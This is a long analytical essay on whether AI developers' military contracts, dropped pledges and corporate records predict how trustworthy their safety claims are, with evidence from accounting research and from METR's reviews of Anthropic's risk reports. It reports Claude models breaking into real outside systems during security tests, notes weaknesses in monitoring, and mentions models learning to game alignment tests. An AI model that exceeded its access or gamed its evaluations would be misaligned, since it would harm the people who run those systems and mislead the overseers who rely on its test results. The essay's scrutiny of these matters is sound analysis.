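People who trust a developer's test results less because it supplies an army, or more because it turned down a Pentagon demand, assume that the contract and the safety claim are connected. Four connections are plausible: the same people may make decisions about both, the revenue may give the company a motive to loosen its limits or to hurry, both lines of business may use the same model and safeguards, or the contract may contradict something the company has published. Each connection holds only under certain conditions, and many real contracts meet none of them.

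### How a contract can bear on a safety claim

An executive who misleads a customer might also mislead the public about a test result. That inference works only if the person who handled the contract also influences what the company tests, publishes or releases, and if the behaviour comes from that person's habits rather than from pressures peculiar to the deal. A developer with a dominant founder comes closest to meeting both conditions. Amodei dealt with the Pentagon himself over Anthropic's red lines and is also the company's main voice on catastrophic risk, so his conduct in one matter is some guide to his conduct in the other. The inference is weaker for Google, because Project Nimbus came from its cloud business and the staff who negotiated it in 2021 probably have nothing to do with testing Gemini. Researchers have studied how far bad habits spread inside companies, but mostly outside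 AI.

A contract can also change who works at the company. Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, mentions that OpenAI's lead robotics researcher quit over the Pentagon deal. If the people who leave are the ones who would have objected to a rushed safety test, the company's later claims deserve less trust, even if nobody who stayed has changed. One departure from a robotics team doesn't establish that, but several from a safety team, all giving the same reason, would give outsiders better evidence than a long list of contracts.

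The argument from revenue is probably the most common, and it rests on more conditions than people tend to notice. The buyer must want something that the safety claim gets in the way of, the money or the buyer's leverage must be large enough to move the company, and the company must expect nobody to notice. Military buyers want dependable models as well as compliant ones, so whether the first condition holds depends on the claim. The second condition often fails. *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*, by the campaign group PauseAI, points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in February 2026. That is 150 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract.

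In the same week as Anthropic's refusal, it emerged that the company had scrapped its pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. PauseAI blames the wish to please investors, but Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". On either account, the pressure came from the main business of building and selling general-purpose models. Someone who worries that money distorts safety claims should therefore look at investors and rivals before the army. The exception is a buyer with leverage beyond its own spending, such as Hegseth had when he threatened Anthropic's other customers.

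If two customers get the same model behind the same safeguards, evidence from one is evidence about the other, whatever anyone thinks of the company's character. But a developer can remove some safeguards for one customer without changing the model. Training makes the model less likely to answer some requests, and separate filters, which can be removed, catch part of what gets through. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that ship with the released versions, and Anthropic says this is standard practice for such tests.

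OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to loosen safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Scientific American. If they loosened only the filters, the test results for their public models still apply. But if one of them retrained a model to refuse less and then built its next public model from it, the old results might not apply to that new model. Outsiders rarely learn whether a company changed only the filters or retrained the model.

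A consumer product can also provide evidence about a military one. The Pentagon chose Grok a few weeks before Grok began producing sexualised images in bulk. The part of Grok that made the images isn't necessarily the part that drafts memos for a staff officer, so the images may be weak evidence of how the Pentagon's version behaves. They are better evidence about the managers who decided the safeguards were ready, which matters for the Pentagon's version if the same managers approved both.

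A contract that contradicts a company's published commitments can reduce trust in its safety claims, whatever its motives. This holds only if the commitment covered the conduct and was in force at the time, and the company knew what the customer was doing. The reported use of Claude to identify targets in Iran probably didn't break Anthropic's published commitments, because the military had its own terms. But by publishing those terms, the company could have avoided giving readers of its public policy a false picture.

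### Broken promises and contested values

Critics often conflate the charge that a company broke its own promise with the charge that it does something they oppose. Only the broken promise bears directly on honesty. A pacifist and a general could agree on whether OpenAI kept its word and still disagree completely about whether it should sell to the Pentagon. The moral objection may matter more, and it is a good reason to boycott a company or leave a job there. But a developer that openly sells what it said it would sell gives nobody a new reason to think it fakes its test results.

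In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine things Anthropic had done that he thought fit poorly with its reputation for caution, and Amodei publicly answered with his own list. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) sets out both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Four of Calvin's items are business decisions: designing chips in-house, signing computing deals worth $500 billion, spending heavily on speeding up AI research, and letting Claude lead 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his September call for the industry to slow down.

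Anyone who wants AI development to slow has reason to oppose all four. They would count against Anthropic's honesty only if the company had promised not to do them, whereas Amodei had asked for restraint from the whole industry. A person can campaign for higher taxes without paying extra in the meantime. Still, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. That pace doesn't make the warning false, but it gives readers some reason to wonder how urgent its author thinks it is.

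Two other items on Calvin's list do concern the reliability of Anthropic's statements. In a letter to Congress, the company wrote that the break-ins during security tests were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its own September assessment judged the models' behaviour misaligned. This is the strongest of the nine items because Anthropic made a claim about its model to people who relied on it, and the claim didn't hold up. It has nothing to do with customers. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

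The other is the dropped training pledge. Unlike a usage policy, a pledge to hold back no matter what rivals do is a promise about the future, meant for the time when rivals press ahead. Dropping it at that point comes close to breaking it, even if the company announces and explains the change. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility, and he may be right, since a pledge that binds only the most careful lab could hand the lead to a careless one. But the pledge was a poor forecast of what the company would do, so readers who relied on it should give the next one less weight.

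Some critics object to military AI in principle. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV called in his first encyclical to "disarm AI", according to The Next Web's *Mistral's Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare*. Staff at Google DeepMind have protested against sales to Israeli and US forces. In the strongest form of this view, a defence contract disqualifies a company, whatever its test results or contract terms. This is a serious moral position with a long history, but it settles only whether to support the company, not whether its published results are accurate.

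Two arguments link a company's military work to the honesty of its safety claims. The first is that people who help an army kill have no conscience the public can rely on. This assumes they think they are doing wrong, and many think the opposite. Reuters' *Mistral defends AI use in warfare, rebuts Pope criticism* (2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied to the Pope that Europe needs its own military AI for as long as threatening adversaries use theirs. If an executive regards defending Europe as a duty, signing a defence contract is no evidence that he would lie. The second and better argument is that classified work gets a company used to withholding information and prevents outsiders from checking what it says about that work. This justifies doubting its claims about classified systems, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt results for a public model that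 anyone can test.

### Is an open seller of weapons software more believable?

Mistral makes few promises about how customers use its models, so it has few to break. In AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026), Mensch says that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". Anthropic announced red lines, then showed in court that it cannot see whether the military respects them. Someone comparing the two could reasonably find Mistral more believable, even though it sells AI for weapons.

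People who hear of a red line tend to infer both that the contract forbids a use and that the use does not happen. Anthropic can vouch only for the first, while Mistral gives people no reason to infer either. Anthropic could fix this by stating plainly, whenever it mentions the red lines, that it cannot observe compliance. The red lines would then not damage its credibility, and they would still give it grounds to end the contract if a breach came to light.

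Mistral's clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the company has not made the kind of commitments it could have broken. Mensch also risks little by being candid. Defence ministries like to hear that a supplier offers them "total sovereignty over weapons operation", so his frank statement also helps Mistral sell to them.

A developer that is open about its customers may not be candid about other things. xAI is as open as any developer about wanting military work, but its January announcement about Grok's images left most readers thinking that the problem was over. The safety claims of Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, need the same checking as anyone's. He told AFP that Mistral always deploys its models "in environments where we can unplug them". AFP also reported that smaller Mistral models could go into drones that act autonomously. A supplier that guarantees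 its customer sovereignty over a weapon presumably can't also unplug it remotely. Mensch may have meant that the customer can, but that would be a different claim, and a doubtful one for a drone out of radio contact.

Mistral's customers make one kind of safety claim more believable. The company wants to ensure "that the model behaves the way you've told it to", and armies reward this kind of dependability, though not refusals. A seller that is open about its business is therefore more credible when it describes what its products are for. Its claims about how its models behave towards everyone else initially deserve the same trust as its competitors' claims.

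### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be reliable, meaning that it keeps promises when keeping them is expensive, or unreliable. When the lab does something, how far the outsider should change that belief depends on how much more likely the act was from one type of lab than from the other. Starting from 50%, the new probability that the lab is reliable is the chance that a reliable lab would act this way, divided by the sum of the chances for the two types. If a reliable lab would do it with probability 0.2 and an unreliable one with probability 0.6, the new probability is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 25%. Every number in the table is invented.

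| What the lab does | Chance if reliable | Chance if unreliable | New belief that it is reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drops a published limit after winning a contract | 0.2 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Signs a contract within its published policy | 0.7 | 0.8 | 47% |
| Refuses a lucrative term | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Refuses a lucrative term when refusal also brings good publicity | 0.4 | 0.3 | 57% |

Reliable labs sometimes drop limits, perhaps because the old wording was clumsy, so the first row doesn't take the belief to zero. The second row moves it by three points, because most labs, reliable or not, would sign a contract that their policy already allows. Nobody can estimate the inputs well enough for a three-point change to mean anything.

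Ten similar contracts should lower trust little more than one does. Once outsiders know that a lab is willing to sell to the military within its policy, nine more contracts are nearly certain from either type of lab. Applying the second row ten times would bring the belief down to about 21%, but that wrongly treats the contracts as independent. Later contracts matter if they differ in kind, for instance if the tenth is the first to involve weapons.

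The third and fourth rows concern costly signals, which publicity weakens by compensating the lab for refusing. If publicity makes an unreliable lab refuse three times in ten instead of one in ten, a refusal raises the belief that the lab is reliable only to 57%. If it makes both types of lab equally likely to refuse, the belief stays at 50%.

Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) think publicity explains much of Anthropic's refusal. In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, they call Amodei's stance admirable but "primarily posturing". They argue that branding matters a great deal because the top models perform about equally well, and that a reputation as the moral AI company may be worth more than the lost contracts. They add that Anthropic knew what it was getting into when it accepted the Pentagon's money and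 a partnership with Palantir.

The public's reaction fits their argument. In the week after the refusal, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, by the company's count, and it became the top AI app in more than 20 countries, according to Fortune (2026). One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% in a day after OpenAI announced its own deal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Claude had been growing quickly since January, so the refusal may not explain all of the new sign-ups.

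But Sanders and Schneier weighed the gain in reputation against the lost contracts, and Hegseth's threat had put far more than those contracts at stake. Four months later, *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them* (Kahn, 2026) was still describing how defying the administration had hurt the company. A company seeking only publicity would have had to bet that a surge of app downloads would outweigh a ban covering its business with every military contractor. That seems an unlikely bet, so a figure of 0.3 for the unreliable lab is probably too high in this case, and 0.1 may be too low.

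Outsiders can still learn something about a company's future conduct from a refusal it made for the sake of its reputation. A company that profits from looking principled has a reason to keep its promises for as long as customers are watching. That makes its visible promises more believable, including red lines that journalists follow closely. It makes claims about internal testing much less so, because a lab that cares only about its image loses nothing by skimping on tests that nobody will see.

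Amodei's list of Anthropic's sacrifices can be examined in the same way. It includes supporting SB 53, a California AI law, when regulation was unpopular, applying strict biological filters, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei accepted that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agreed that the items involved substantial sacrifice, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. Outsiders learn nothing about a lab's reliability from an act it had no real choice about, however much it gave up, because an unreliable lab would have done the same.

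Anthropic's record for the last week of February includes a refusal and a dropped pledge. Using the table's numbers, the refusal multiplies the odds that the lab is reliable by four and dropping a limit divides them by three, leaving the probability at 57%. If the refusal is adjusted for publicity, the probability is 31%. These figures are rough, because Anthropic didn't drop the pledge for a new contract and the two decisions were not independent. The calculation still shows where people disagree, since those who admire Anthropic and those who distrust it can accept the same list of events and differ only on how likely an insincere company would have been to do each thing.

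Sanders and Schneier don't think the public should settle such questions by judging character. They think the Pentagon should pursue military strength within the law, companies should posture to win customers, and nobody should assume that either is acting in the public interest. They want laws against military uses of AI that the public finds unacceptable. Strover agrees that "there is no real hero here" and thinks that ranking companies as better or worse distracts from deciding which values should govern the technology. Both essays are persuasive about surveillance and weapons, which legislators could regulate. They are less useful to a regulator or hospital that has to decide this month whether to believe a test report, because a law can't make the report accurate.

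### Direct evidence: METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this claim with smaller ones, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely.

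Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the report's conclusion but not with much of its reasoning. Their best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They thought the report's methods could not confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that those methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

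Outsiders could not have learned any of that from facts about Anthropic's customers. The customer list also has little bearing on this claim, because the *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use than from models working inside Anthropic. If so, the users who matter most are the company's own staff and AI agents.

Direct evidence can also be weak, as the same arithmetic shows. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a reviewer would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. An endorsement then raises belief in the claim to 82%. If the reviewer's methods often miss the danger, and it would endorse a false claim 60% of the time, an endorsement raises belief to only 60%. These numbers are also invented, but the doubts in the October review put it closer to the weaker case.

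The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal *Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers could test the report's argument but had to trust Anthropic for many of the facts, so the company's honesty still mattered.

METR had far more access for two publications in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had written in the public *Risk Report* that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa,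 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The public sentence was defensible because it matched the central estimate, but it left out the doubt that mattered most to anyone asking whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold. This is a small piece of evidence about candour. It is more useful than most evidence a contract could supply, because it lets us compare what the company told the public with what it believed about the same fact.

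METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is respectable on both safety and commercial grounds, and METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. But readers cannot check the redacted evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic.

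*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no access that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit. METR's findings have hardly flattered Anthropic, which is some reassurance. In May, METR reported that Anthropic's evidence alone would probably not have persuaded it that the risk from automated research was very low, and that it agreed only because of evidence from outside the company. But an evaluator's dependence on a developer would show mostly in what it decided not to pursue, which published reviews can't reveal.

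Better access wouldn't remove the need for judgement either. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. When a model scores well on an alignment test, it can be hard to tell whether training has just taught it to game the test. Cotra proposes publishing more of the underlying evidence so that outsiders can debate it instead of relying on an evaluator's verdict.

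Some of the most useful evidence about honesty comes from what a company discloses against its own interest. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counted the embarrassing admissions in the August document in Anthropic's favour, as long as it wasn't leaving out something worse. The admissions included that Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents work with access to sensitive resources. Unlike a refused contract, such disclosures are evidence about safety reporting itself.

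Evidence from a developer's portfolio adds little when outsiders can run the test themselves or a reviewer can read the raw records. It is also a poor guide to competence. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts from its security tests, Anthropic reported three break-ins by its models. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, the company noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which led it to a fourth break-in. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An outsider with a complete list of Anthropic's contracts could not have told from it that the first search was incomplete.

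A developer's customers, contracts and other products are more useful as evidence about claims that no reviewer can test, such as promises about future conduct or statements about classified systems. Even if METR read every transcript Anthropic has, it would still not know whether the company will hold its next red line. Anthropic's refusal in February and the pledge it dropped the same week are among the best evidence available on that question.

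## Does misconduct in one part of a company predict misconduct in another?

Much of the evidence on this question comes from accounting research, because corporate misconduct in the United States leaves public records. Regulators publish the fines they impose for pollution or unsafe workplaces, and companies that misstate their earnings have to correct them publicly. Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017) compared the two kinds of record using 22,885 yearly observations of companies from 1994 to 2011. Companies that had broken rules on product safety, competition, worker safety, civil rights or the environment were more likely to misreport their finances. Differences in executive pay, governance and internal controls did not explain the link.

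*Non-financial corporate misconduct and earnings restatements* reports that companies were more likely to restate their earnings in years when a regulator fined them for something else. Such fines also predicted restatements in later years, and the size of the fines mattered too. This is useful to outsiders because they can see a fine soon after a regulator imposes it, but they learn of an accounting error only after the company has found and corrected it.

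Both studies count only misconduct that somebody caught. A pollution fine may lead auditors to look harder at a company's books and find more errors, even if the company made no more than its rivals.

### Culture or pressure

Shared culture is the obvious explanation for the link. If managers reward staff for cutting corners on safety, staff may learn to do the same with the accounts. If this explanation is right, a company's conduct in one area, good or bad, should resemble its conduct in others.

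Financial pressure could also lead to misconduct in several parts of a company, even without a shared culture. Raghunandan's *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* found that wage theft, the illegal underpayment of workers, was more common at companies that had only just met or beaten their earnings targets, and when executives' personal liability for it fell. While wage theft went undetected, it tended to come before financial misconduct, and companies that got caught were then more likely to turn to financial misconduct. It looks as if managers needed good results and changed their method when the old one stopped working. In *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Raghunandan suggests that the two go together because underpaying workers raises profits at once, whereas other violations may take longer to do so.

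Stricter enforcement against one kind of misconduct may lead a company to commit another kind. An AI developer that tightens its chatbot safeguards after a scandal still faces whatever pressure made it loosen them, and may instead cut back on internal testing to save time.

### Executives who break rules in private

Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, looked for a link between private and professional conduct using data hacked in 2015 from Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. They matched paying users to professionals by name and billing address. Of 960 Chicago police officers with substantial complaints against them, 2.9% had paid accounts, compared with 1.3% of similar officers with few or no complaints. The gap was similar for 1,319 financial advisers with misconduct on their records (3.3% against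 1.4%) and for people the US financial regulator had sued over white-collar crime.

They also studied public companies. In an average year, 5.6% of those in their sample faced a securities class action or restated their accounts. The probability was 5.6 percentage points higher, or about double, if the chief executive or chief financial officer had a paid account. Even so, nearly nine in ten companies with such an executive had no infraction in a given year. The estimate depends on only 95 executives, and Griffin and his colleagues could not fully rule out that companies already inclined to misconduct had hired them.

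In the same study, accounts held by other senior executives did not predict corporate infractions, and the share of users at a financial firm did not predict misconduct by its advisers. Both results suggest that the character of the person at the top matters more than a company-wide culture. This supports giving more weight to contracts that a developer's chief executive negotiated personally.

Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud, but those who owned luxury goods were not. Infidelity is legal but usually breaks a promise, so in both this study and the one on infidelity, the private conduct that predicted fraud or other misconduct involved breaking a law or a promise, not just doing something many people dislike.

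Most military contracts are lawful and openly signed, so this research gives little reason to treat them as a warning. It is more relevant to the New Mexico verdict that Meta misled consumers, or to xAI's handling of Grok's sexualised images. As a rough guide, suppose that misconduct elsewhere in the company is twice as common at unreliable labs as at reliable ones, which is close to the ratio in the police and adviser samples. Someone who thought a lab had a 50% chance of being reliable would then lower that estimate to 33% after learning of one case.

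A record in the same line of work is better evidence. Griffin and his colleagues cite earlier research in which financial advisers with past misconduct were about five times as likely to commit misconduct again. For AI developers, the equivalent record is whether their earlier safety claims turned out to be true.

### Good deeds as cover

Moral licensing is the tendency to treat a good deed as permission for a bad one, or to use it as cover. While a shared culture would make conduct similar across a company, moral licensing would make good and bad conduct appear side by side, so a good record in one area would be no reassurance about another.

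In August 2019, 181 members of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, signed a statement committing their companies to serve workers, communities and other groups as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 of the signatories with other public companies, weighted to match them on size, profitability and other features. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have broken a federal rule in 2018 or 2020. The gap was 14.3 points for labour law and 10.8 for environmental law, two subjects the statement specifically addressed. The signatories did not improve relative to their peers after signing.

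The period after signing was short and included the pandemic, and weighting may not remove every difference between very large companies and the rest. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suspect that some companies signed to distract regulators from their records, but they could not test that motive. Still, the promise was easy to make, since nearly all the chief executives signed without asking their boards. A developer's general statement that it cares about humanity is about as easy to make and deserves similarly little weight.

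Kotchen and Moon (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, tested whether companies pair good deeds with bad ones. They used about 80 yes-or-no ratings of 2,914 public companies from 1991 to 2005, covering strengths such as generous giving and concerns such as hazardous waste. When a company's concerns rose by one standard deviation, its strengths rose by 0.10 to 0.19 standard deviations the next year. The lower figure is more trustworthy because it comes from comparing each company with itself over time. Companies with governance problems, such as high executive pay, improved in most other areas but not in governance.

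The bad deeds came first in this study, so the good deeds look more like compensation for past harm than a licence for future harm. The effect is small, and the ratings may exaggerate it. Earlier research that Kotchen and Moon cited found that a company's environmental strengths in these ratings did not predict its later environmental record, so some companies may have just got better at earning credit. Kotchen and Moon called the relationship causal in 2011, but dropped the word from the abstract of the journal version (2012).

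The study also recorded whether each company was involved in a controversial industry: alcohol, gambling, tobacco, firearms, nuclear power or the military. Involvement had no significant link to a company's good deeds in any version of the analysis. The category combines arms makers with brewers, and the study did not measure whether either group was less honest. But the result does not support the suspicion that companies do good to make up for selling to armies.

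A company's culture can lead it to break rules in several areas, and the same company may also do good works to make up for its misconduct. One that has paid fines for pollution may be more likely to falsify its accounts and also more likely to fund a school. An outsider should therefore treat broken rules elsewhere in the company as a modest warning and give very little credit for good works elsewhere.

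### Did developers that kept one White House commitment keep the others?

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 technology companies to accept eight voluntary AI commitments on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

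The average company met 53% of the indicators. The table compares overall scores with scores for protecting model weights. These files contain the trained model, and a thief would need them to copy it.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Protecting model weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% |
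| Meta | 67% | 0% |
| Average of the ten others | 41% | 0% |

Companies that kept one commitment tended to keep others. The five that scored any points for protecting model weights met 79% of the remaining indicators, while the eleven that scored none met a little under half.

These scores aren't a measure of character, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves. A company with diligent staff writing policy documents would do well on almost everything. Some commitments also fitted some companies badly. Several of the eleven companies that scored zero for security mostly don't build models. A company may also have good reasons not to describe its defences. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but many companies that generate neither got full marks. The six companies in the table all belong to the Frontier Model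 Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance partly to help members meet commitments like these.

There were exceptions to the pattern. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. Inflection met just 37% of the indicators overall, while OpenAI, the top scorer, missed the one on team authority. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even where a company also did something contradictory. The rule was consistent, but it means a company can score highly despite the sort of conduct that led to the New Mexico verdict.

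Cost and commercial interest seem to explain the scores at least as well as character does. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is close to advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. A company's record of keeping promises that help it sell is poor evidence of whether it would keep one that meant giving up a product launch.

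### Four military bans and four pause pledges

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each loosened a ban on military use and weakened or abandoned a pledge to pause if their models neared a danger threshold. These were four of the six top scorers in the White House study, which is less surprising than it sounds, because a company has to make promises before it can retreat from them. The institute's reviewers complained that the companies kept changing their conditions for pausing and had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to check how severely the reviewers judge the changes, but the companies themselves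 published the changes.

Anthropic and Meta retreated less on military use than the other two companies, since they kept bans with exceptions. The pattern doesn't show that one retreat predicts the other, because all four companies made both and none kept one promise while dropping the other. xAI and Mistral can't serve as comparisons because neither had a military ban to loosen.

One possible explanation is that these companies share a tendency to treat a published promise as a description of what suits them at the time, and that revising one makes it easier to revise the next. Their leaders have a say over both usage policies and safety frameworks, and the research on executives would lead us to expect a link in that case. The institute also found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and their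 positions on legislation, a gap that extends well beyond military work and pausing.

The other explanation is competitive pressure. Some of the revised pledges now depend on what competitors do, as we'd expect if the companies feared falling behind. The four companies have different founders and business models, so they are unlikely to all have the same defect of character. Military work creates a similar temptation, since a developer that kept its ban would leave the business to xAI and Mistral. But fear of rivals doesn't explain everything. OpenAI dropped its military ban in January 2024, before the other three loosened theirs, so it wasn't copying them and may simply have wanted the customers.

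The Pentagon dispute is the best available comparison, because Anthropic refused terms that its three rivals accepted in the same or similar form. The companies were under similar pressure and responded differently, so disposition must have some effect. But in the same week that Anthropic risked billions of dollars over two red lines, it gave up its training pledge, and a co-founder pointed to competitors as a reason. Keeping that pledge might have let its rivals overtake it. Pressure therefore probably explains companies' conduct on the pause pledges better than disposition does.

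If the companies broke their promises because they are all careless about them, outsiders should be more skeptical of everything they publish, including test results. If the cause was competition, outsiders should mainly be more skeptical of promises that become harder to keep as rivals advance, and this applies to every developer, including a new one that has never broken a promise.

The most useful data for telling a common disposition from competitive pressure would be a dated archive of every commitment each developer has made, including minor ones that have little to do with rivals, such as keeping a whistleblowing policy public. If a common disposition is the cause, companies that weakened their pause pledges should also neglect these minor commitments, whereas if competitive pressure is the cause, they should mostly keep them. Wang and colleagues published their scores and evidence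 for all 480 combinations of company and indicator, so someone could score the same 16 companies again and see which commitments have slipped since 2024.

If a developer's record on promises changes sharply under a new chief executive while its market stays the same, that points to its leaders' disposition rather than market pressure. Internal documents, like the emails that emerged in Anthropic's lawsuits, could show whether managers were worried about a particular competitor when they rewrote a pledge, or had never expected to keep it.

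An agreement binding all the leading developers would be the clearest test of whether competition is what keeps a company from slowing down. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. Neither has committed to going first. A sincere company afraid of its rivals would make this offer, but an insincere one could make it without risk as long as nobody expects the condition to be met. If governments did secure such an agreement, a company that still carried on could no longer blame its competitors.

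## Does exposing inconsistency make companies change?

Without a binding agreement between developers, the main thing holding each of them to its promises is the fear of being publicly caught breaking one. Staff, journalists and campaigners try to create that fear. Their efforts work only if people care enough about inconsistency for the company to suffer, and if the company responds by changing its conduct as well as its wording.

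### Why people punish hypocrisy

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jordan, Sommers and colleagues argued that people dislike hypocrites mainly because they feel deceived. Someone who cheats but condemns cheating leads others to assume that they don't cheat, and gets undeserved credit.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies that tested the idea in its title. In the first, 619 people read stories about misconduct such as doping in sport or cheating on a take-home exam. A character who condemned the misconduct seemed more trustworthy and likeable, but only if readers didn't know how the character behaved. In the second, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that". In the third, readers thought worse of an illegal music downloader who condemned downloading than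 of one who falsely denied doing it.

The fourth study tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it themselves. Readers judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth study, hypocrites who confessed to a different but equally serious offence were not judged as leniently. If people judge companies the same way, Anthropic's frank admissions about its training mistakes would not help excuse a gap between its red lines and what the military does with Claude, though an admission about the military use itself might.

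In experiments by Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), participants read a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. They judged the company more hypocritical when they read the statement first. That fits the deception theory, since people who read the promise first have had time to believe it, while people who read about the conduct first can take the promise as an attempt to do better. A company could reduce the damage by preparing its audience for criticism.

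A 2019 paper, *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales*, found that consumers buy less from companies that falsely claim to be socially responsible. It combined two experiments with ten years of data on 3,308 firms.

### How a good reputation protects a company

The halo effect, the tendency to let one good impression colour judgements about unrelated things, works in the other direction. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Chernev and Blair, 2015) found that people rate a company's products as performing better when they know that it does good works, even ones unrelated to its business, such as giving to charity. The effect is weaker when people think the company is acting out of self-interest. According to Kellogg Insight (2015), products whose value is hard to judge can gain the most. A chatbot's safety is much harder to judge than the quality of a pair of shoes, so safety claims are probably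 unusually prone to halo effects.

A good social record may sway prosecutors too. Hong and Liskovich (2015), in *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. Companies with better social records paid about $2 million less in fines, although their bribes were no smaller or less serious on the available measures and they cooperated no more with investigators.

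The more socially responsible companies' bribes might still have been milder in ways nobody recorded. In *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019) therefore used the length of the legal code in each company's home state to isolate differences in social responsibility that should be unrelated to the bribe. They estimated a penalty discount of $14.3 million, or 65%. The two estimates are so far apart that the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The larger one also assumes that state law affects penalties only through social responsibility.

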